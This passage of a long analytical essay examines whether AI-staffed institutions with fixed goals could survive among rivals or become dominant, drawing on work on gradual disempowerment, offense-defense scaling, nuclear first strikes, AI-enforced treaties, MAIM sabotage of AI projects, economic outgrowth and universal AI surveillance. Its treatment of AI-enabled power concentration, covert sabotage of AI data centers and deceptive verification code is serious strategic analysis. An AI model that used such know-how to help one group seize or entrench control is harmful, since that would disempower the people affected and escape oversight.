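In practice the mistakes would overlap, because someone wrongly flagged by one system would probably be flagged by the next. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Still, today's bottleneck is largely a shortage of human investigators. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* emphasizes that China's control still depends on a dense network of neighborhood committees, local officials and police. No government has yet tried to do without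 these people, so the research on China can't show how well that would work.

### When states stop needing people

In Tilly's account, war also benefited some of the people being ruled, because rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to make concessions to those who could provide them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence on citizens is a large part of why modern states serve them as well as they do. Even a dictator needed people to staff the police. A state that wanted a productive economy also needed educated workers, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights.

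Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this need. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, because they depend little on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state that insisted on human officials and officers would then fall behind those that didn't, so competition between states, which once led them to invest in people, would push them to replace people with AI.

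AI can reverse a state's incentive to invest in its citizens. Suppose a school program costs 1% of a state's revenue and makes its citizens 3% more productive. If taxes on citizens' work provide 80% of revenue, the program raises revenue by 2.4%, and even a ruler who cares only about weapons will pay for it. If AI does most of the work and taxes on citizens' work provide only 20%, the program raises revenue by 0.6%, which is less than it costs. A state that keeps the program for its citizens' sake then ends up slightly poorer than a rival that cuts it.

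The historical half of the argument is weaker than it may look. Stalin needed workers and soldiers as much as anyone, yet his government killed millions of them. Caplan notes that it also developed nuclear weapons amazingly fast by making them the overriding priority. A state's need for people limited how badly it could treat them, but only very loosely, and the need sometimes took generations to have any effect. South Korea and Taiwan, which Kulveit and colleagues offer as examples, invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later.

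What AI alters depends on how smoothly automation proceeds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose power for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted in the meantime. Unemployed citizens can still vote, strike or riot as long as the state relies on some of them, and serious unrest could interrupt that progress by disrupting the supply of chips and electricity that automation needs.

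The effect on an institution with fixed goals depends on what those goals are. One that wants its citizens to flourish used to get back some of what it spent on them through taxes and military strength, but would get none of it back once AI did the work. One that is indifferent to its citizens would lose its main practical reason to treat them decently, and its rivals would no longer gain much advantage by treating theirs better.

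The order of automation also matters. A state that automates its factories before its army still has to worry about whether its soldiers will obey, while one that automates its army first still needs its workers, though they have lost much of their power to influence it.

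## How an institution could last among rivals

Loyal AI officials and soldiers might save an institution from a collapse like the Soviet Union's, but rivals could still conquer it or outgrow it. To last, it needs a way to keep stronger competitors from taking what it has. Assadi considers what could do this as part of the broader question of whether people will choose the long-term future at all.

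Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. Competition set up on purpose, such as a market with rules, doesn't count, and neither does a compromise that leaves every power a little dissatisfied. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which the geographer Jared Diamond called the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

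Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent such a future: a world government, a strong defense advantage, or agreements to ban practices that people dislike but that give an advantage. An institution with rivals can't have the first, but the other two are still possible. A strong defense advantage would let it ignore what its rivals were doing.

### How much protection defense gives

Distance made the Andaman Islands easier to defend, so the islanders didn't have to grow as much food or raise as many fighters as people on the mainland. It also meant they didn't need anyone's agreement to be left alone.

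Their protection ended when ships improved. Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and diseases the settlers brought killed most of the Great Andamanese. The Sentinelese, on a small island nearby, still live largely undisturbed, but only because India, a much stronger state, leaves them alone and forbids outsiders to land there.

How well a defense advantage protects an institution depends on how rich its rivals are. Suppose an attacker has to spend $k$ units to overcome each unit the defender spends. If a rival has $W$ times the institution's income and spends all of it on attack, the institution must spend a fraction $W/k$ of its own income to stay safe.

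| Rival's income | Attack costs 3 times as much | 20 times | 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the institution's | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 9 times as large | Impossible | 45% | 4.5% |
| 99 times as large | Impossible | Impossible | 50% |

If defense has a 20-to-1 advantage, an institution can hold off an equal rival with a twentieth of its income and spend the rest on its goals. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports this with a model of two states that choose how much to arm. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals and the wars that happen are large.

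A fixed advantage of $k$ to 1 protects an institution only temporarily against a rival that keeps growing faster. If the two start equal and the rival grows one percentage point a year faster, each doubling of $k$ protects the institution for about 70 more years. Even an advantage of 200 to 1 would fail after about 530 years. The institution can ignore its rivals forever only if the gap stops widening, as it might once resources run out, or if it has a defense that extra spending can't overcome.

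### When extra spending stops helping the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) describe defenses of that kind in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, increasing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of several places along a border. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight in one place, and the defenders have an advantage wherever the armies meet. Suppose there are ten places, each has room for one unit of troops, and the attacker loses two units for each unit of defenders it defeats.

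| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

A defender with a small army has to leave some places thinly held, and the attacker can exploit them. With five units, the defender can put half a unit in every place, which is enough to stop a full unit, the most that fits in one place. Beyond that point, making the attacker's army a hundred times larger makes no difference in the model. It probably would in reality, because the model has only one round of fighting, and a much richer attacker could keep sending new waves until the defenders ran out.

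The cyberattack model works similarly. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some of them at random. If the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds and repairs $D$, the attacker can expect to have

$$A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws left to use. With 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 if each side finds 10, and 25 if each finds 50. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if the defender finds them all, the attacker has none, however much it spends.

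An AI-run institution's defenses are probably still weakest against cyberattack, because its officials and soldiers are software and may all share the same flaws. If attacker and defender each find 99 of 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect to have found about one that the defender missed, and one may be enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe think better tools for finding flaws automatically could help either side in the short run. More searching helps attackers at first, but if everyone's tools find the same flaws, defenders can repair the ones attackers are about to use. In the long run, defenders should win if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. One practical advantage of staying the same is that an institution that rarely rewrote its most important programs could do this more easily.

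Missile defense doesn't seem to follow this pattern. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. About 4% of the missiles get through, or 4 out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000. The defender might try to block every path by launching a huge number of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones could come closer to filling the sky around a target, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

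### Nuclear deterrence

The weakness of missile defense helps an institution that relies on nuclear weapons. These weapons can deter an army they couldn't stop at the border, by threatening more damage than the conquest is worth. Being poorer than its rivals therefore matters less to a nuclear power, as North Korea shows. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output might have significant leverage over one with the other 95%.

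*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile. With the letters slightly changed, an attacker gains from striking only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)L}{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate.
- $L$ is what the attacker loses if the other side does retaliate.
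- $I$ is the cost of making the attempt.

Suppose an attacker loses 10 by attempting a strike and another 1,000 if the target retaliates. With a 10% chance of destroying all the weapons, the prize would have to be worth more than 9,100 to justify the attempt. At 50% the threshold falls to 1,020, and at 90% to 122. Anything that helps an attacker find hidden submarines, disable launch systems by cyberattack or shoot down the few surviving missiles raises this chance, $\pi$, and makes a strike more tempting.

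Assadi warns that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world. If everyone could block them, the side with better conventional weapons might win instead.

Deterrence is also weaker against a rival like the imaginary Forge, which has no citizens to lose. With only a 10% chance of a successful first strike, the threshold drops from 9,100 to 550 if Forge would lose 50 from retaliation instead of 1,000.

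### Distance in space

Distance could protect an institution more permanently than weapons. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A rival in another group could then never reach the institution, however much money it spent.

An institution would have to survive until then, and its rivals might be inside the same group of galaxies. Star systems could be easy to defend in the meantime because an attacker has to move its weapons over enormous distances. But nobody has fought a war between stars, and on Earth the advantage has shifted repeatedly between attackers and defenders. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favored defenders only until attackers found ways past them. He thinks a defense advantage has to last until people have discovered essentially all the technology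 there is, after which nobody could invent a new weapon to overcome it.

### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

An institution that can't defend itself without heavy losses might still be able to make peace, because war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. The first expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30, so both would do better with any deal that gives the first state between 50 and 70.

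The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway, and Assadi builds on both. One is that the states may have different information. If the first state thinks its chance of winning is 80% and the second thinks the first's chance is only 40%, the first will demand at least 70 and the second will insist on keeping at least 50, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

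Sharing the evidence would solve this, but military secrets often lose their value once an enemy knows them. For example, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, it might help an enemy find them. Assadi suggests that states might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that something is true without revealing anything else. But technology might improve deception more than honesty.

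Fearon's other reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose both states agree on the 60% figure and the second gives up 60 units of territory. The first is now stronger and might have an 80% chance of winning a war over the remaining 40. The second would expect to win 8 from that war and lose 10 by fighting it, so it would have to surrender the rest. A second state that foresees this does better to fight at the beginning, when it can expect 30.

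A value-stable institution has less of this problem if it can prove that keeping its word is one of its final goals.

### AI systems that enforce treaties

States could also make promises credible by putting something at stake. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining a climate treaty should deposit money and forfeit it if they cheat. Suppose cheating is worth 30, and a country that inspectors catch gains nothing and loses its deposit. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a deposit of more than 30 makes cheating a loss on average. If they catch only a tenth, the deposit has to exceed 270. But no deposit is large enough if a successful cheater could seize it along with everything else.

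Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without waiting for orders. MacAskill describes a similar arrangement for entire countries, in which two governments would agree on a treaty, train all their military and police AI systems to uphold it, and let each other verify the training. Neither government could then break the treaty by ordering its forces to attack, because the forces would refuse. MacAskill thinks such treaties could bind countries indefinitely, and that both sides might want one to avoid the waste of war.

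Verifying the AI systems could be very difficult. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 programming contest held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Contestants had to write software for inspectors to check whether an object is a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look honest to experts but let a country pass off fakes as warheads it had dismantled. The winning program altered how much data the test compared, so an object with very little nuclear material passed.

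That was a short program that people could read. A neural network has billions of numbers instead of readable instructions, and even its developers understand only part of how it works. Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, but Assadi points out that a system built like today's might find its own code about as hard to read as we find our brains. MacAskill's proposal depends on future methods for understanding AI systems in detail. Inspectors would also have to repeat their work whenever either side upgraded its forces, and be sure they had seen all of those forces.

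### An agreement among locked-in powers

Suppose five equally large powers with fixed goals agree to stop competing. Each keeps its territory, and none may spend more than a certain share of its output on growth or weapons. Unlike ordinary governments, they face no election or coup that could bring in a leader who wants to abandon the agreement, and their founders could make keeping it a final goal.

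Assadi thinks coordination might get easier if people's values became more alike, perhaps because they learned more or reasoned better about morality. Locked-in powers can't change their final goals in this way. If one wants to end a religion everywhere and another exists to spread it, they will stay opposed for as long as both survive. Agreement is easier if each power's goals need only limited territory or money, since it then gains little by taking more.

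People have sometimes managed to share a valuable resource without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved over one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

Whether one defector could undo the agreement among the five powers depends on how fast it can gain on the others. If it secretly grows five percentage points a year faster, it needs about 28 years to become larger than the other four combined. That gives the others plenty of time to notice and respond, and their threat to start competing again may be enough to keep it from cheating. A defector working on better AI or a decisive weapon might need only months, and it might do the work in a few buildings.

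A newcomer that starts with a thousandth of the world's output and grows five percentage points a year faster than everyone else needs about 138 years to produce more than the rest of the world combined. The five could easily crush it while it is small, but to be sure of doing so they would have to watch everything that people and AI systems founded within their borders and prevent anyone from settling unclaimed places, including those in space.

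A league that did all this would look much like a world government. Assadi admits that the boundary between the two is fuzzy, and wonders whether the United States was one state or many in the 1780s, under the Articles of Confederation. Even a perfect league would control only its own civilization. Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem of competition comes back whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

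### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals could keep one another in check without much trust, through a system of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if a rival tried to build AI capable of dominating everyone else, any major power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first through covert tampering or cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing the data centers. If every power expects this, none has much reason to try to build such AI.

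They want states to make this threat more orderly by agreeing on which steps would provoke which responses, allowing AI-assisted inspections, and perhaps building off-switches that several states control. States would also avoid making their AI projects too hard to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972 with a treaty that limited their missile defenses, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

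MAIM is relevant even to institutions that run on AI of about human level, because a rival's superintelligence could end any balance of power they had reached. Critics doubt that it would work:

- MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that states can't clearly define or observe the point at which sabotage should start. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the trigger, but AI takes over research gradually, and by the time it does all of it, a rival may have very little time to react.
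- The same essay argues that sabotage only delays a project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the famous computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have hit.
- AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) emphasizes how hard it is for states to follow each other's progress in AI.
- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), add that a victim may not know who attacked it, and that states may not consider AI threatening enough to justify military action.
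- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project gets sabotaged. If so, it might as well continue and hope.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM too much by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on threatening to retaliate after an attack, so nobody has to survive a first strike or identify a saboteur. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think vague threats can work, since no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond.

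Their answer to Rehman is less convincing. They say a state that races anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal how aggressive it was. That might slow the state down and help others justify stronger measures, but by arguing this they concede that the threat of sabotage alone may not stop a determined rival.

How well rivals can check an AI institution depends largely on whether its AI projects stay easy to monitor and sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is fairly hopeful, because states could deliberately improve their ability to do both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

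MAIM has a special drawback for an AI-run institution. The AIs serving as its officials and generals would run in data centers, as would its research, so leaving those data centers open to attack would expose its whole government. The institution might keep its research on separate computers that rivals could inspect and destroy, but it would then have to convince them that it did no research on its other computers.

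MAIM is also supposed to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will prevent the most dangerous projects "for some years" while states work out something easier to verify. It could help several powers get through the period when one of them might otherwise pull ahead, but an institution meant to last a million years would need something else afterward.

### The chance that nothing stops competition

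Written as a formula, Assadi's minimum for the chance that competition decides the future is

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G)\; P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\; P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C)$$

Here $G$ is a world government, $C$ is strong coordination and $D$ is a strong defense advantage. These may be related, so each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier conditions having failed. For example, a technology that makes attack easy might also make it easier for one state to conquer the world, so a world without a world government is more likely to have a strong defense advantage.

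Suppose, for illustration only, that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government ever forms, a 70% chance that coordination fails if none does, and a 50% chance that defense has no strong advantage if coordination also fails.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 1 − 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Separate powers with strong coordination | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
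| No coordination, but a strong defense advantage | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| None of the three | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.21 |

The minimum is therefore 21%. The true figure could be higher because each condition only makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government might break up after a million years, a short time compared with how long Earth will remain habitable, or its leaders might let competition continue. If competition still had a 10% chance of deciding the future when one of the conditions held, the total would be about 29%.

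The 21% also assumes that humanity survives and stays in control of its AI systems. Someone who put the chance of failure at 10% would lower the minimum to about 19%.

Making the minimum small takes a lot of confidence. To bring it down to 1%, someone equally sure of all three conditions would have to give each about a 78% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones had failed.

The middle two rows matter most for an institution with rivals. In this example, they account for 39 of the 60 percentage points where no world government forms, so such an institution would have about a 65% chance of existing in a world where something could protect it. Its chance of lasting would be lower, because a strong defense advantage doesn't help an institution that has already lost its territory, and other powers could coordinate against it.

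### Whether lock-in needs a single ruler

MacAskill argues that an institution could survive among stronger rivals as long as defense keeps its advantage over attack. He focuses on the time when people begin to settle space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them, so the original division could last indefinitely. Letting groups keep whatever they reach first would favor the most powerful groups at the time, and an auction would favor the richest. An institution slightly behind its rivals at that point could keep its smaller share forever, while one that had already lost almost everything would stay tiny.

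The day might come fairly soon after AI starts to speed up technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

An institution could also secure its future in stages, rather than a million years in advance. MacAskill describes a world government that expects to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then uses those 20 years to prepare for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last and carried a 10% risk of failure, the government would have about a one-in-six chance of surviving through its seventeenth period, when it would pass a million years. If it faced a 10% risk every decade instead, it would have practically no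 chance of lasting that long.

An institution with rivals could try the same approach, but its risk falls only if it becomes secure faster than its rivals become dangerous. The rivals can also use each period to prepare. A treaty or a lasting advantage of defense over attack might let all of them become safer.

However, MacAskill thinks the most likely result is one country or alliance far stronger than all the others, rather than several equal powers. He expects this because AI that improves itself could turn even a small lead into a decisive one.

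## Whether one institution could become dominant

An institution that can't rely on treaties or strong defenses could still escape competition by becoming dominant. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic superiority could keep it for millions of years, but they assume it already has that superiority. With AI of roughly human ability, an institution would probably have to outgrow its rivals first, and no country has yet outgrown the rest of the world.

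### The British precedent

The industrial revolution began in Britain and raised its share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, by Assadi's figures. Britain also went from being politically marginal to being a leading military and diplomatic power. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from about 15%, roughly where China and the United States are now, to something like 95%.

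Going from 15% to 95% of world output would be a much bigger jump than Britain's rise from 1% to 15%. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it is fairer to compare the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's. Britain's ratio rose about 17-fold, from 1/99 to 15/85. The same increase would take a country from 15% of world output to about 76%. Reaching 95% would require an increase of more than 100-fold.

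Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) uses a smaller figure for Britain, an eightfold rise, but starts the United States at about 25% of world output. A similar rise would bring the US share to about 70%. At either 70% or 76%, one country would be far richer than any rival, but the others could still afford to arm themselves.

Britain also failed to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and rebuilt the machines there largely from memory. By 1900 the American economy was well ahead of Britain's.

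### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same shares of the world economy forever. Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this. An economy could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would keep getting faster. In the simplest version, with no trade and no copying of technology, a country's output after $t$ years is

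$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is its starting output and $k$ is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world acts as one economy and starts at 4%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
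|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output two months later, so it has to stop working before then. But the larger economy gets most of its advantage near the end, when growth is fastest, and Davidson thinks output might eventually double within weeks.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to become dominant. If the United States has 25% of world output, the countries that produce the other 75% can trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already have that much.

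Even a country with more than half of world output can't make everything it needs. Semiconductor production, for example, relies on steps carried out in different countries. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's output, so it could threaten to end trade to demand better terms, or gradually reduce its dependence on other countries. If its output later doubled every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss.

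Partners might refuse to join a coalition that planned this, because they could be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments could reassure partners. An institution with provably fixed goals might find it easier to reassure them, as long as those goals included keeping its partners.

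Davidson also considers a single company that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories. It would have to double that stock every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI arrives, so the company would probably lose its monopoly first. In a later note in the essay, he calls success more plausible, but only because the company might by then have AI well beyond the human level.

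### When a lead fades and when it hardens

Davidson's formula assumes that rivals can't copy the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, drops that assumption and asks when a temporary lead in AI would keep growing anyway. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Once the leader's head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

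$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx}{dt} &= \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z,h)\\
\frac{dz}{dt} &= \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z-h,\,0)\\
\frac{dh}{dt} &= \mu y + \lambda_h h
\end{aligned}$$

- $x$, $z$ and $h$ are the leader's advantages in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. $y$ is its advantage in income. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are equal.
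- $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_z$ and $\lambda_h$ describe what each advantage does by itself. A negative value means it fades, for instance because the follower copies the leader. A positive $\lambda_x$ means better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- $\beta$ measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and $\rho$ how much better AI increases use.
- $\mu$ measures how much extra income goes into hardware, and $\tau$ how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use.

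The lead grows if $\lambda_x$ is positive. It can also grow when every advantage would fade on its own. With plenty of hardware, this happens if $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. If the advantages in quality and use would each fade at 20% a year, the right side is 0.04, so it is enough for $\beta$ and $\rho$ to each be slightly above 0.2.

A hardware shortage usually makes this much harder. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the condition becomes $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$. With the same 20% rates and a $\mu$ of 0.05, $\beta$ has to be above 0.6. But if the leader passes that threshold, the shortage starts to help it, because it can afford to build data centers faster than the follower.

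Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and randomly chosen values for the unknown quantities.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead grows, but the leader ends up less than 100 times as rich | 28% |
| The leader becomes at least 100 times as rich | 51% |

The leader in the middle group was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Longer head starts made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

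The 51% depends on the range of values Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant that AI progress fed on itself in about five-eighths of the runs by assumption. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. The other 82 came from the roughly 1,500 runs in which a lead in AI quality would have faded by itself, so only about 5% of those runs produced such a gap.

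This makes dominance look much less likely without superintelligence but doesn't rule it out, because AI researchers of human ability could also speed up AI research if a country ran millions of them. Sytsma based the upper limit for $\lambda_x$ on estimates that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast.

The simulations also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength effort to slow the leader's AI research and cut off its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases where progress did not feed on itself, but in only 6% of the cases where it did. Limiting the leader's sales and influence in other countries alone worked much less often. Earlier action was generally more effective.

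The model leaves out alliances and war. It assumes that AI can replace people at every task and stays under its owners' control, and that the rate of catching up is fixed. Sytsma notes that if copying got easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. Even a hundredfold advantage in income would not give the leader military control of a nuclear-armed follower.

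### How quickly rivals catch up in AI

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. An American company with the best AI would want to sell it abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. The AI might instruct German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but it would have to give up a lot of income and stop its own companies from competing for customers.

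Today, rivals catch up in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best commercial models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

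Other measures give somewhat different gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model at the level of cybersecurity ability the leaders had reached six to seven months before. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tuned their models to the public tests. None of these comparisons can include models that companies keep to themselves, so the real leaders may be further ahead.

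A three-month lag matters more when growth is faster. If a follower's whole economy were always 93 days behind the leader's and output doubled every year, the leader would be about 19% richer. If output doubled every month, the leader would be about eight times as rich, and if it doubled every two weeks, about 100 times. With growth that fast, the follower could copy every invention on schedule and still be far behind in any contest that took less than three months.

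Automation might also make secrets easier to keep. Spies and rival companies learn a lot from people who talk, change jobs or take bribes. A company whose researchers were all loyal AI systems would have far fewer people to watch, though it would still have to guard the systems against theft.

### What export controls do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The controls probably account for much of this gap, though American companies have also spent far more on data centers.

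So far this imbalance has not produced a similar gap in the quality of models. Chinese models' lag in cybersecurity shrank while the controls were in force. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, put it at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Nobody knows how large the lag would be without the controls, and Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them.

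Chips probably matter more for the number of AI workers a country can run than for the quality of its models. With equally good models and seven times the computing power, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. Rivals can download a model in a day, but Sytsma estimates that building a data center takes up to five and a half years and a chip factory up to six and a half. Export controls could therefore help a leader become dominant even if its rivals matched its best model.

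Davidson thinks the most likely way for one side to outgrow the other is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls in order to pull ahead of authoritarian countries. In the policies Sytsma simulated, the follower restricted the leader instead. A follower can do this only if it controls something the leader needs and can't quickly replace.

### Why rivals might not unite in time

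Many theories of international politics predict that states will join forces against one that threatens to dominate them. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance, and one state often came to dominate the rest. In ancient China, several states repeatedly formed alliances against Qin, but Qin bribed officials, made separate deals and conquered its last rival in 221 BC.

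These coalitions have trouble because each rival benefits from stopping the rising power even if it leaves the fighting to others. Suppose stopping it takes 90 units of resources and is worth 30 units to each of nine rivals. Together they would gain 180, but a state that acted alone would lose 60. Waiting also looks sensible while the danger is uncertain, and the rising power gets stronger in the meantime.

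Coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler, so attempts to stop a dominant power don't always fail. Wohlforth and colleagues found that dominance was more likely when the leading state could administer what it conquered and when no new powers could join the contest from outside. AI officials would remove much of the difficulty of administering conquered territory. No outside powers remain on Earth to join the contest, because every state already belongs to the same international system.

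On the other hand, all the systems in the study were regional, and no state in them had nuclear weapons. A power that grew rich without attacking anyone might also give its neighbors less reason to unite than Qin did. They would have to decide whether to sabotage or attack a country that was only trading and building.

Rivals may also watch the wrong power. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would control the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Byzantine and Persian empires, and almost nobody would have thought of the Muslim state that would conquer much of the region within decades. A new ideology with loyal AI staff could similarly come from somewhere today's governments aren't worried about.

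### How a dominant institution would keep its position

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could use loyal AI systems for every task it needed to survive, including energy production, manufacturing and command of the army. People and disloyal AI systems could not then seriously harm it by going on strike or refusing orders. They would have to attack the institution, which would have the resources to watch them.

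Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of an extreme version in which an AI system of human ability watches every person all the time. In 2022, computing hardware with roughly the power of a human brain or more rented for about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. A decade of similar declines would bring the annual cost per person down to between $300 and $15,000. They also expect AI to make the world much richer, so they think even this much surveillance would use only a small part of the world's output.

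They doubt that an institution would have to go so far. It would mainly need to control two things:

- **Weapons.** It would stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction or a military force that could rival its own.
- **Departure into space.** People who left its territory could build a civilization of their own and come back as rivals. This would stop being a danger once the institution's own colonists held all the resources within reach.

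The institution might also have to suppress ideas or technologies that could disturb its AI systems, but Finnveden and colleagues think this probably wouldn't be necessary. Rebels couldn't win over truly loyal staff, so the institution could let people say what they liked. It could even let them vote to change some of its policies, if its goals allowed that.

Their main uncertainty is about cyberattacks. Different governments run different systems, so one flaw is unlikely to bring them all down. If a single institution ran everything on similar software, a hacker might be able to do worldwide damage.

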